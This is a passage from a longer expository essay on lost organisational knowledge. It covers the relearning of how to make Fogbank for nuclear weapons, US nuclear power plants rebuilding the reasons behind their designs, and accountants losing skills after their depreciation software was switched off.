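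Documentation would have helped Knight most during the 45 minutes of trading. A note that "yes" had once started Power Peg could have helped the technicians connect the emails with the runaway orders and see the danger of removing the new code. But the documentation would have had to be up to date. Someone describing Power Peg in 2003 would have correctly written that it stopped when a customer's order was filled. The 2005 change made this untrue, so a technician who read that description on 1 August 2012 might well have ruled out Power Peg as the cause.

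## Fogbank: a nuclear weapons material the United States had to relearn to make

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The case involves manufacturing rather than software, and the ignorance was of a different kind from that at Knight Capital and Debian. Somebody at Knight had once known what Power Peg did, and somebody at OpenSSL had known what the deleted line was for. But the people who first made Fogbank produced usable material for years without knowing one of the reasons it worked, so they could not have passed that reason on even if they had never retired.

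### How production stopped and had to start again

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s for warheads such as the W76, which the US Navy carries on its submarine-launched Trident missiles. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production. It later dismantled the Fogbank facility, except for a pilot plant that had made small quantities for tests. Nobody was then planning to build more warheads that needed the material.

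The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. It began refurbishing old warheads to last another 20 to 30 years instead of designing new ones. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a recently created agency within the Department of Energy, began work on the W76, which required new Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), few records existed of how workers had made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left.

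NNSA knew this was one of the program's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to practice in the pilot plant while builders worked on the factory. It also considered developing a substitute that would be easier to make.

The factory was due to open in March 2005. It was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied, and the manager of the W76 program had no authority to settle the matter. The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time available to relearn how to make Fogbank.

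Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because NNSA had moved funds to other weapons. When it resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques significantly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

NNSA dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its report on the lessons of refurbishing the W87 warhead, NNSA had cautioned against the reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again." There were also better reasons for the decision. Computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy wanted the material that had proved itself in nuclear tests. Since nobody could test a substitute in the same way, making the refurbished warhead as much like the old one as possible was the safest way to be confident in it.

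In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue," which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished W76 was still a year late, in September 2008. In the meantime, the Navy had to replace aging parts in its existing warheads.

GAO put the resulting cost overrun at $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. NNSA spent another $23 million on the substitute, which it had taken up again in 2007, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, ready to start work. The overrun was therefore more a cost of the delay than of recovering the knowledge, and it does not include the planned cost of the new factory.

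### The impurity nobody had specified

In 2009, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was responsible for the W76's nuclear components, explained what had gone wrong in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained," an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. As TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts, most of the original workers were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records, working in a building that met modern health and safety requirements. The Fogbank they made was purer than the old material and did not work as intended, because it lacked an impurity that turned out to be essential.

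The original makers had never specified this impurity or controlled its amount. Their purification method left some behind. The modern method removed more of it, which would normally be an improvement, and nothing in the records suggested otherwise to the new team.

The new team's failures resembled some that the original scientists had noted. The old process may therefore have been less reliable than its years of output suggested, working only when enough of the impurity happened to be present. Once investigators understood the impurity's role, they worked out the right concentration. The team then added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

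Outsiders cannot check this explanation because the material is classified, but Los Alamos had little reason to make up a story in which the country's weapons makers had not understood their own product.

Y-12 may well have lost some tacit knowledge when its staff retired, such as an experienced worker's ability to tell by feel that a batch is going wrong. But as far as the public accounts show, nobody in the 1980s knew about the impurity's role, even tacitly.

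### Did the United States forget how to make it?

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material." NNSA denied this in an August 2009 list of questions and answers, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to use it, but had closed a factory and later had to build a new one from scratch. It considered such difficulties normal for any technically complex material. It conceded that the loss of experienced staff had complicated the task, but said that all the problems were solved and that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product."

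The denial is hard to reconcile with the earlier record. GAO reported that NNSA recognized early in the program that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. In December 2008, the agency also wrote that it generally agreed with GAO's classified report, which the public version summarizes.

However, NNSA had a point about the recipe. Enough of the records survived for a new team to rebuild the process, and the fact the new team was missing had never been in them. The original workers could have run into the same failure in a modern plant with modern purification. They might have found the cause sooner, since some of them had seen bad batches before, but there is no way to know.

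Other critics blamed management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in 2009 that poor planning and incompetence at NNSA mattered at least as much as the lack of trained workers or modern facilities. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded from the Los Alamos article that restarting production had only needed some emphasis. Both groups were answering people who cited Fogbank as a reason to build new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones, so they had an interest in making the problem look easy to avoid. But GAO's evidence supports much of their criticism. The delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay in the whole program.

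Even if the factory had opened on time, giving the engineers another year, they would still have had to find the impurity. NNSA's schedule had no allowance for delays, which was especially risky for this material because nobody can predict how long it will take to discover something missing from the records.

### What auditors found later

Auditors have since found related problems elsewhere in nuclear weapons production. In March 2014 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that NNSA's sites could not always find "as-built" definitions and drawings, which record how a weapon was actually made. Officials at Pantex were "concerned and surprised" at how difficult the search was, according to the audit as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Classified Nuclear Weapon Drawings Missing at Labs* (2014).

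At Los Alamos, the information system let people change classified drawings without an approved change notice. When auditors asked about undocumented changes to one drawing, officials could not explain them and said they "assumed" the changes were needed. The reasons for these changes would have been much easier to preserve than the role of Fogbank's impurity, because whoever altered the drawing presumably had a reason and could have written it down in a sentence. The inspector general concluded that neither NNSA nor its sites had prioritized maintaining original weapons information over the decades.

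GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2019) examined the explosives used in about 100 different components of American nuclear weapons. The government had stopped making some key explosives in the early 1990s, and NNSA had only one container left of one specialized material. As Reichmann (2019) reported in *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts*, GAO found that NNSA lacked the knowledge to produce some materials because people had not documented the recipes well or had rarely practiced the processes. Pantex also had trouble hiring because it competed with the Texas oil and gas industry for workers. In 2018, Pantex estimated that it would need 211 full-time employees, but it had 172 in November of that year.

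Reichmann adds that rust from rafters and grass blown through cracks in the walls had contaminated batches of explosives in the aging buildings. Unplanned ingredients usually do this kind of harm, so it was reasonable for the engineers to make cleaner Fogbank.

By 2025 NNSA had set up a central office for explosives, was stockpiling materials at risk of running short and had identified new domestic suppliers. Even so, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) counted 66 risks that NNSA had identified in the supply chains of 11 key explosive products. NNSA's documents listed properties that are hard to specify, including purity and surface texture, and some material from its main supplier, the Army's Holston plant, had failed to meet specifications. This problem is milder than the one with Fogbank, because NNSA at least knows that these properties matter.

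### What a record cannot hold

If an engineer at Y-12 had written down every step of the Fogbank process in 1985, with the reason for each, the document would have described the purification step but not the impurity that the step failed to remove, because people can record only what they know. A column for software developers published by Microsoft (2016) used Fogbank to argue that even a major investment in documentation cannot catch everything.

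Thorough records are still worth keeping. The new team could not have rebuilt the process without the old records, and better ones would have saved it work. Notes on what people saw can be useful even when nobody could explain it. If the original makers had filed a full chemical analysis of each batch, including substances they considered unimportant, their successors could have compared the old figures with their own. The original scientists' notes on failed batches were also useful in this way, because the new team could recognize the same pattern of failure.

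Written measurements record only what the makers chose to measure, but a later team can examine a sample of the old material with new instruments to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. Old stock can also give a team more time, as NNSA found when it refurbished the B61 bomb in the same years as the W76.

The B61 contained a plastic that NNSA no longer made, and the agency had hoped to reuse the existing supply. Tests showed that the plastic did not function properly under certain conditions, so NNSA tried and failed to develop a better one, which added $11 million to the program's cost. GAO found that those conditions came from military requirements written in the 1960s and that the armed forces no longer used the bomb that way. The US Strategic Command, which was responsible for reviewing the requirements, should have caught this during a study in 2001 and 2002. The command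 took two years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary and another two, until March 2006, to change it. NNSA could then use the original plastic, which it got by taking apart retired bombs.

The engineers working on the B61 had the opposite problem from those making Fogbank. They had a clear written requirement and followed it, but nobody had checked whether the reason for it still held. They needed someone in the armed forces who knew how crews now used the bomb and had the authority to change the requirement, rather than samples and measurements.

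Continued production might have exposed Fogbank's impurity more cheaply than the emergency effort did. If Y-12 had kept making small amounts, it would probably have adopted the new purification method while the old process still worked. Bad batches would then have followed a single known change, and the staff could have gone back to the old method and compared the results. Instead, NNSA resumed production after a gap of more than a decade with new people, a new building and a new purification method, any of which could have caused the problem.

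Keeping a production line open for a material nobody currently needs is expensive, and in the early 1990s the government did not know that it would want Fogbank again. The pilot plant offered a cheaper way to keep practicing, at least from 2000, when NNSA knew it would want the material. The problems Reichmann reported in 2019 included rarely practiced processes and a shortage of staff, which suggests that more urgent work was still taking priority over practice. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has since devoted an issue of a magazine to how it preserves and shares weapons knowledge, through both its archives and the training of new people.

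## How nuclear power plants rebuilt the lost reasons for their designs

Y-12 had closed its Fogbank facility years before anyone needed the missing knowledge, but American nuclear power companies discovered a comparable loss in the 1980s while their plants were running. Their engineers were changing safety equipment without being able to find out why the original designers had arranged it that way. Over the following decade, most of the industry searched for the reasons, and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept unusually detailed records of the search.

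A plant's design basis consists of the functions its systems must perform and the limits that govern their design. For an emergency pump, it would include the flow the pump must deliver during an accident. Companies called recovering this information reconstitution, which means searching for missing design documents and selectively recreating those that nobody can find, for example by redoing a lost calculation.

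### What inspectors found

In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio temporarily lost all water supply to its steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. At a November briefing transcribed in NRC's *Subcommittee on Plant Operation* (1990), Brian Grimes, an NRC division director, told some of the agency's independent advisers that the agency realized after Davis-Besse how many faults in safety systems originated in engineering. Carl Michelson, one of the advisers, mentioned motor-operated valves that staff had adjusted incorrectly because of problems with the design basis.

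NRC teams examined individual safety systems in depth and found some that would not have worked in an emergency. Grimes said the agency and the companies agreed on the cause in many cases. Companies had controlled design changes poorly, and their engineers lacked the documents they needed to "really know why the system was configured the way it was."

*An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991) gives examples from late 1985 and early 1986. One was at Turkey Point in Florida, where valves in the backup water supply ran on compressed air, with nitrogen in reserve. The plant's procedures and operator training were based on the nitrogen lasting 15 to 20 minutes, which nobody had tested. In a later test, it lasted 6 or 7 minutes. The plant had also halved the pressure at which the low-nitrogen alarm sounded, without an adequate safety evaluation.

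Engineers at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska disconnected two of the 60 cells in a safety battery to lower its peak voltage during charging. They used a 1979 list of electrical loads to judge that the remaining 58 cells were enough, but nobody had updated the list to include equipment added since then.

The case at Arkansas Nuclear One comes closest to Chesterton's fence. The NRC had approved the plant's design on the understanding that it would include check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction. The company took the valves out of the design because of operational concerns, without considering what they were for. Without them, a broken steam line combined with a single electrical failure could have emptied both steam generators and cut off their emergency water supply. Someone could have looked up the reason for the valves in the NRC's approval.

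Inspectors were looking for problems, so these cases are weak evidence of how common such mistakes were. But the plants had all been producing electricity normally. A safety system is needed mostly in an emergency that may never come, so years of smooth operation reveal even less about it than about a payroll program.

### Why drawings were not enough

Imbro divides design documents into inputs, analyses and outputs. The inputs are what the designer had to satisfy, such as regulations, industry standards and the reactor manufacturer's requirements. The outputs are what builders and operators use, such as drawings, purchase specifications and lists of valve settings. Calculations and other analyses show that the equipment in the drawings meets the requirements.

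A plant's drawings show what equipment it contains, and the regulations show roughly what that equipment is supposed to achieve. Only the analyses show the equipment's margin, which is how far its performance could fall before it failed to do its job. Anyone who wants to change the equipment needs to know that margin.

In *Design Document Reconstitution Programs Initiated by Utilities*, Taylor (1990) sent the NRC's commissioners guidelines for reconstitution written by the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), an industry body. Their sample entries pair each requirement with its rationale. In one, a valve that protects a pump has to open within four seconds. The designers wanted it to open as fast as was practical. Suppliers could make valves whose stems moved an inch per second, and this valve was four inches across, so the designers specified four seconds. According to another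 document, eight seconds would have been acceptable. An engineer who had only the requirement would reject a replacement valve that took five seconds, even though it would be safe.

Another sample entry concerns a relay that resets part of the system for inserting control rods, which shut down the reactor. The relay is set to 45 seconds, give or take two. The accident analysis requires at least 40 seconds, so that all the rods are in before the reset. The suggested upper limit of 50 seconds just keeps the wait reasonable and has "no specific engineering significance." An engineer who knew the reasons for these limits, and not just the 45-second setting, could safely consider a longer delay but would be wary of a much shorter one.

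Many of the reasons had nothing to do with safety rules. Imbro gives the example of a heat exchanger that cools the reactor after shutdown. Its designers may have sized it so that the plant could start refueling within a day, because every day of shutdown costs money. A company that collected only the reasons behind its regulatory commitments would miss this one. Imbro therefore wanted design-basis documents to include all the reasons for the final design.

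#### How designers had read the rules

Michelson thought the hardest thing to recover was how a past designer had interpreted a regulation. Regulations are often general, so a designer has to decide what they require of a particular pump or cable before calculating anything. Decades later, the regulation is still in print and the calculation may be in a file, but the designer may never have written down that decision. "He might have had quite good logic on what he did," Michelson told the NRC briefing, but later engineers would never know.

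Gene Imbro, the NRC section chief who wrote the 1991 assessment, agreed this was a problem. He had seen engineering firms disagree about what the same code meant, so a later engineer could not safely assume the original designer had read it in the obvious way. Michelson doubted that anyone could recover these interpretations for existing plants and wanted the NRC to require them in future.

Tony Pietrangelo of NUMARC was more hopeful. He agreed that companies had the most trouble finding the reasons for specific choices, such as why a pressure setting was 750 pounds rather than 700. But some had succeeded by interviewing the original engineers who were still around, and by reading letters and the minutes of meetings held 20 years earlier. Much of the useful material was in files that an old engineer had kept at his desk. Companies were relying on papers that nobody had meant to preserve,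 which is a reason to record why people make such decisions when they make them.

### What the survey found

In 1989 an NRC team led a survey of six power companies and one reactor manufacturer, General Electric, spending two or three days at each. The power companies' plants ranged from older ones, such as Robinson and Fort Calhoun, to the fairly new Susquehanna and Diablo Canyon. Because the survey covered so few companies and the visits were so short, it could identify kinds of problems but could not measure how common they were across the industry.

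Records for the newer plants seemed adequate. Those for the older plants did not support every aspect of the original design, partly because the companies had built them before the NRC's main quality-assurance rules applied. Many early owners also had seen no need for the designers' files. Imbro told the NRC briefing that when inspectors asked such companies for calculations, they replied that the contract had not included them: "We bought a plant, we didn't buy the design so to speak."

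Buying the calculations later was expensive. Manufacturers regarded much of the information as proprietary and let customers see it but not keep it. Engineering firms had to search files that nobody had controlled for 20 years and then vouch that they still described the plant. Owners of similar reactors formed groups to share the cost of having the manufacturer do the research once. Grimes thought that a company commissioning new work could get the documents fairly easily if it required them while firms were competing for the contract.

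Imbro said some companies seemed to be spending $20 million, $40 million or $60 million on reconstitution. Some also told him that half the engineering hours in a modification went on trying to retrieve documents. This was their impression, which nobody appears to have checked by timing the work, but if it was roughly right, a company that modified its plant often could recover part of the cost in saved labor. J. Carroll, who chaired the briefing, said Pacific Gas and Electric had spent $7.5 million on a decent database of components alone, because staff had to go and look at about 70,000 components in each of its two reactor units.

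Some companies doubted that the work was worthwhile. One paid a contractor for trial documents, judged them to be embellished descriptions of systems it already understood, and dropped the plan for most of its plant. Companies with large design staffs, usually those with new plants, thought they did not need such documents because the people who knew the design still worked there. Imbro answered that those people would eventually leave and that a company's attention shifts from designing a plant to running it.

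Even Imbro conceded that the gain in safety was intangible and might be hard to measure in the short term. But by 1990, according to Pietrangelo, every company had at least assessed whether it needed a program, and 90 percent of nuclear stations had completed one, were working on one or were running a pilot.

### How companies rebuilt a design basis

The NRC's staff recommended first listing everything an engineer would need to know to show that a system would do its job. They called this list a template. Imbro said, "it's hard to know what's missing unless you know really what you're looking for." An engineer would start with an accident, work out what the system had to do and within what limits, and then name the documents that should prove it could. Only one of the six companies had done this systematically. Another had finished its design-basis document for the electrical system without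 having complete short-circuit calculations for the emergency power supply.

Once it had the list, a team could search the files of the company, the reactor manufacturer and the original engineering firm. Pietrangelo said most companies needed three or four months for each system. Nearly all the surveyed companies had first tried the process on two or three systems, and Imbro expected a well-managed program to take three to four years.

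#### Deciding what to redo

Imbro estimated that older plants might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to regenerate everything they had lost, much of it unnecessarily. The NRC's comments on the NUMARC guidelines, which Taylor included, suggest ranking the gaps by their importance to safety:

| Priority | What the missing document supports |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operating limits in the plant's license, such as pump flows and alarm settings |
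| 2 | Systems that the equipment covered by those limits depends on, such as ventilation |
| 3 | Other safety equipment that has to act in an emergency |
| 4 | The ability of safety equipment to withstand something, such as an earthquake |
| 5 | Ordinary equipment that could damage safety equipment if it failed |

The staff wanted companies to regenerate every missing document in the top category, although a company with good test results could take longer. For documents in the other categories, tests or other evidence that the equipment worked might be enough. If a plant had lost the calculations for its pipe supports, for example, engineers could recalculate a sufficient sample and leave the others alone if the sample showed adequate margins. At least one of the surveyed companies set priorities by estimating how much each gap changed the probability of a core melt. Others used engineering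 judgment, and some put missing documents aside until the end of the program, which Imbro thought a poor approach.

NUMARC also advised companies to record which documents they could not find and had decided not to replace, so nobody would search for them again. Howard's advice to the payroll office to write down that a reason is unknown applies the same principle.

#### Checking the documents against the plant

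A recovered calculation could be correct for the original plant but not for the plant as later modified. Imbro wanted engineers to inspect the equipment and check whether it still met its design basis after 20 years of modifications. He had noticed people finding a calculation for a pump and checking it off without asking whether its assumptions still held. Most of the surveyed companies' programs did not include a technical review of old calculations.

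The combined effect of small changes was especially easy to miss. An engineer might correctly decide that one more electrical load or a slightly heavier valve made no difference and leave the main calculation as it was, but enough of these changes could make the calculation wrong. None of the six companies had dealt with this problem vigorously. The NRC's staff suggested logging the small changes so that engineers could add them up before the next modification.

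The plants then had to keep the documents current, which was difficult at this scale. One company had 165,000 drawings, and the survey team saw individual drawings with as many as 15 to 20 changes not yet added. Another company warned against trying to control every detail. A single pipe support has welds, a paint color, and anchor bolts, each with a length, a torque and a locking device. Staff who tried to verify all of this would soon have more data than they could use, most of it inconsequential.

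#### Who should do the work

Some companies hired contractors to do all of this. Imbro objected that the contractors would leave with much of what they had learned, and that the company's own engineers would receive documents they had not helped write and might not understand or trust. He did not expect every company to do the most specialized calculations itself, but he thought each one needed staff who could ask the right questions about them.

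This advice fits Naur's view that people cannot rebuild the theory of a program from its documents alone. Nuclear engineers were better placed than his programmers, though, because they could sometimes question the original designers and could test the equipment. Their purpose was also narrower, since they needed to know only whether a particular pump had enough margin for a particular change. They could often determine this with a new calculation, even if nobody ever learned the original designer's reasoning. But they could not realistically follow Naur's suggestion to discard the old design and start again.

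### Is a system unsafe because its justification is missing?

A company that searched its files thoroughly was bound to find gaps, and had to decide whether to keep running the plant. Its license required it to act if a safety system was inoperable (unable to perform its function). Some companies at first treated a missing document as proof that a system was inoperable, and began to shut down until they had recreated the document or established that there was no problem. Paul Shewmon, another adviser at the NRC briefing, summed up their logic as treating a plant as safe while the company was ignorant of the gap, but not once it knew.

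Imbro replied that nobody had called the shutdowns a good idea. People had been confused and had chosen what seemed the safe course. But shutting down a reactor is also risky, and NUMARC's guidelines warn that doing so unnecessarily puts demands on safety systems and staff. Shutting down for every missing page would also have punished the companies that searched hardest.

The NRC and the industry settled on a presumption of operability. If a document was missing, engineers could presume the system worked, provided they had some technical basis, such as test results or operating data. They had to decide within a time suited to the system's importance and reconsider whenever they learned something new. If the evidence showed the system could not do its job, they had to act at once. NUMARC told companies not to use the presumption to put off necessary action. It also recommended reviewing all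 of a system's discrepancies together at the end, because several that were harmless individually might be serious in combination.

The rule for changing a system was much stricter. The NRC's staff wrote that nobody should modify a plant without enough information to show that adequate margins would remain, and that engineers had to regenerate any missing calculation the change depended on. An old pipe support without a calculation could stay in service, but an engineer who wanted to hang a heavier pipe from it had to do the calculation first. This is more practical than Chesterton's rule, because the NRC would accept new proof that the altered design was safe even if nobody had recovered the original reason.

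The presumption is weakened by what people accept as evidence. At the briefing, Imbro said that a missing piece of paper did not make a system inoperable if it had "been working fine for all these years." That is a good argument for a pump that runs every day, but a weak one for equipment that has never faced the accident it was built for, as Turkey Point's nitrogen supply showed.

Companies also feared that they would spend millions on a search and then be fined for what they found. The NRC changed its enforcement policy to waive fines for all but the more serious violations that companies found this way, and in 1990 it was considering not citing the less serious ones at all. Thomas Murley, who headed its reactor office, told regional staff not to inspect the voluntary programs directly, because that would discourage companies from having them. Inspectors could still examine a safety system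 and ask for the documents that supported it. These policies made it easier for companies to be honest, but they also meant that the NRC would not routinely check how thoroughly each company searched.

### What happened after 1990

NRC's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000) reports that the commissioners issued a policy statement in August 1992 stressing the importance of current and accessible design documents. They told every company with a power reactor to assess its documents and decide whether it needed a reconstitution program. Meanwhile, the agency cut back on the large team inspections that had exposed the problem. Companies had found these inspections burdensome and were already following the NUMARC guidelines voluntarily.

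In 1995, design problems emerged at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and elsewhere, which made the NRC doubt whether companies could keep their plants within the design basis. Its inspections in 1996 found broad weaknesses at some plants. The official safety analysis differed in places from the actual equipment or procedures, and some of the deficiencies could have stopped required equipment from working. On October 9, 1996, the agency wrote to the chief executives of all the nuclear power companies, asking for information that would give it more confidence that their plants matched their design bases.

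In their replies, the companies described programs for maintaining the design basis. In some cases the NRC could not reconcile these assurances with a company's record, so it sent more inspectors. It also reviewed the lessons of Millstone and Maine Yankee and concluded, among other things, that it needed to clarify what "design bases" meant, even though its regulations had defined the term throughout. The agency and the industry had always agreed that the design basis was important but had disagreed about what it included. They settled on a set of examples only in 2000.

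The later inspections led to several enforcement actions and uncovered some problems that posed a significant risk. But the NRC judged the companies' programs "generally effective" overall and planned no further industry-wide action.

#### Counting the problems

The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (November 2000) counts more than 3,100 reports in which companies disclosed design-basis issues between 1985 and 1997, or about 240 a year. The annual number was between 155 and 184 until 1987, then jumped to 254 in 1988, after the NRC had begun team inspections on a broad scale. It was down to 194 in 1995 but rose to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997, when the agency was again paying close attention.

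In 1997, 70 percent of the reports cited design errors dating back to the original license as a cause, while only 14 percent cited later modifications. Most of the errors had therefore been there for years, and people found them when they looked. The voluntary programs of the early 1990s had evidently missed many of them. Reconstitution also involved more than finding lost documents, because engineers who rebuilt a justification sometimes learned that the original one had been wrong, as it was for the unprotected variable on Ariane 5.

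Crystal River 3 in Florida shows how hard it is to judge a program by such counts. Its owner was apparently the one surveyed company that had used a template, since the diagrams in Imbro's example came from that company's program. At the 1990 briefing, Imbro also praised the company's computer system, which let staff look up everything about a valve by its part number. In 1997 Crystal River 3 reported 37 design-basis problems, more than any other reactor and about seven times the average of 5.1. Its good records may have helped its engineers find errors that others missed, or the program may have failed to correct those errors earlier.

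Most of the problems were minor. Of those it ranked, the study classified only a small fraction as potentially significant for risk, although it left out 114 reports on earthquake and fire protection because the methods for assessing those risks were too uncertain. From 1990 to 1997, as companies reported more problems, a shrinking share of the reports involved events that could have been steps toward reactor core damage. The NRC decided it was asking for too much paperwork, and from January 2001 companies no longer had to report a condition merely because it was outside the design basis.

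### The design authority

Imbro uses "design authority" to mean the organization responsible for maintaining a plant's design basis and making sure the drawings and specifications reflect it. He told the 1990 briefing that companies got into the most trouble when their engineering group did not have this role, particularly at some Tennessee Valley Authority plants. The operations department runs the plant, so it naturally decides which changes it wants. But a department mainly concerned with keeping the plant running may see a check valve as a nuisance, as the company in Arkansas did, so someone else needs the power to ask what the valve is for.

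The companies in the survey organized their engineering in very different ways. Their central nuclear engineering staffs ranged from 30 to 270 people. At some companies, the operations department controlled the design and hired the central engineers as consultants, who had to compete with outside firms on price. Many plants had system engineers, who each looked after particular systems and inspected them regularly. These engineers understood how their systems worked, but Imbro cautioned that they might not know the decisions and trade-offs behind the design. None of the six companies had given an engineer at headquarters long-term responsibility for the design of a particular system.

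The idea has since become international guidance. In 2003 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recommended that every company operating a nuclear plant set up a design authority within its organization. The IAEA's safety requirements for plant design, revised in 2016, call for a formally designated entity in the operating company responsible for the safety of the design throughout the plant's life. This entity's duties include keeping the necessary design knowledge available and up to date. Outside firms such as the reactor manufacturer can act as "responsible designers" for parts of the plant and keep the detailed knowledge of those parts, but the operating company remains responsible for the whole plant.

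Operating companies use this arrangement because none of them can employ an expert on everything in a reactor. It also makes them depend on firms that may close, merge or raise their prices, so the design authority has to secure access to those firms' knowledge by contract while the firms still have it. The authority needs enough engineers to judge the advice it buys and enough standing to refuse a change that the operations department wants. A small office that is given the title without these engineers or this standing can't prevent a bad modification, even though it can be blamed for one.

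## What accountants had forgotten when their software was switched off

Nuclear engineers who could not explain a design often lacked the document they needed, but accountants at a Finnish firm could see an explanation of their software's calculations by pressing a key. The accountants rarely did so, and when the firm stopped using the software in 2015, they struggled to do work for which they were legally responsible.

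*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, giving the firm the pseudonym AccComp. AccComp had almost 1,000 employees, and one of its units did the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews and a model of how the accountants lost their skills.

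The researchers found the problem by chance in late 2016, when three of the 13 staff they were interviewing at the firm about automation in general brought up the old software. The team then interviewed two people at the company that sold it and went back to AccComp to look for employees who had used both the old system and its replacement, and found three. The 2018 paper therefore draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, most of whom could not compare the two systems. By 2023 the team had done 25 interviews but still counted only four employees who had experienced the loss of skill themselves.

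Nobody tested the accountants' skills before the software arrived, while they used it or after it had gone. The evidence is mostly a few people's memories of a period when, by their own account, they weren't paying much attention. The earlier of the two papers says the firm used the software for more than a decade, while the later one says seven years, from 2008 to 2015. But the interviewees' accounts agreed with each other, and outsiders noticed the resulting errors. Firms also seldom let researchers study a failure like this one.

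### What the software did

When a company buys something that lasts, such as a machine, it spreads the cost over several years, and each year's share is called depreciation. Finnish companies report depreciation both in their accounts and for tax, and the two figures can differ. If a company buys a machine for €100,000 and in the first year deducts €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 for tax, an accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track how it changes. Finnish practice also allows "shelf depreciation," which a company has entered in its accounts but not yet deducted for tax. If nobody adjusts for these differences, they can build up over the years into a large mismatch that is hard to trace.

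The law and the tax office's guidelines gave little practical advice on any of this, so accountants learned it mainly by doing it. A mistake could mean extra tax for the client or, in an extreme case, prison for the accountant.

The researchers call the software FAMSyst in the later paper. An accountant entered the price of each asset and a method of depreciation. FAMSyst calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, allocated the difference and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) points out that the software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. FAMSyst also supplied answers to questions tax officials were likely to ask, and an accountant the researchers call Mary copied these into her replies without thinking much about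 them.

By all accounts, FAMSyst worked extremely well. Tax officials had often queried the firm's reports before 2008, and with FAMSyst they rarely needed to.

### The "luxury feature"

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers decided to replace several systems with a single one. The new system had no functions designed for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do most of that work in Excel. The managers had not fully understood how much FAMSyst did. They did not act on some of the accountants' requests for features in the new system, and the accountants did not know to ask for others. One of the accountants, Amy, said they "kind of did not even know" that FAMSyst performed certain steps or that somebody had to perform them.

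Allocating the depreciation differences was one of those steps. Sue, the most experienced accountant, remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that people had decided to leave out of the new system. They did not know that the feature was the allocation function.

So nobody allocated the differences. The new system still produced balance sheets, and it took the firm a long time to notice they were wrong. According to the 2018 paper, problems began to appear after several months. Sue said it took a year to notice the missing allocations, and by then or soon afterwards two years' worth were missing. According to UQ Business School, the firm learned it had lost skills only when a client found errors. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. Another accountant said AccComp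 would otherwise have faced sanctions.

Howard's imaginary payroll office at least knew about its unexplained rule, but AccComp removed one without knowing it existed. A regression test that ran both systems on a few clients' year-end figures would have shown that the new one left out the allocations. But somebody would still have had to recognize the omission as an error and not a harmless simplification.

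### An explanation nobody read

Pressing F1 in FAMSyst displayed the steps behind whatever the accountant was doing. The accountant could also export a spreadsheet showing how the software had calculated a particular figure. The software had a clear manual, and the vendor ran training sessions. Amy said she had not really used the help function because the software was "so perfect" that she did not need to think about such things. John, the team leader, said in retrospect that they should have used it more.

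AccComp had also made one accountant the "key user," who attended the vendor's training and taught the others what had changed. The firm encouraged the others to attend outside training but did not require it, and it never assessed what they knew. Amy often stopped listening during the internal sessions, since the vendor would build any change in the law into the software anyway. The key user disliked the decision to drop FAMSyst and left soon afterward, and the firm lost much of the expertise it still had.

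Carol, who ran the unit, was highly proficient in fixed assets. After the change, she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was told they came from the FAMSyst report. The people producing AccComp's figures had not learned from her or from the full explanation in the software. Unlike the reviewers of Ariane 5's code, they could easily find the rationale, but they had no reason to look for it. This suggests that making a rationale accessible is not enough to keep it in use.

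The accountants had not all forgotten the same things. Sue had managed fixed assets by hand before 2008 but had lost the ability. According to the 2018 paper, Amy had not done this work before she used FAMSyst, so she had much less to forget. She had experience with standard cases, according to the 2023 paper, but little incentive to learn the difficult ones.

### How the accountants relearned the work

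The accountants could still open FAMSyst offline and view old records for long-standing clients. They copied its tax form into Excel and tried to work out how it had calculated each figure, then compared the old results with their own calculations. This solved some of the simpler cases. They also read the law and the FAMSyst manual, which they had ignored while they had the software, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the tax rules.

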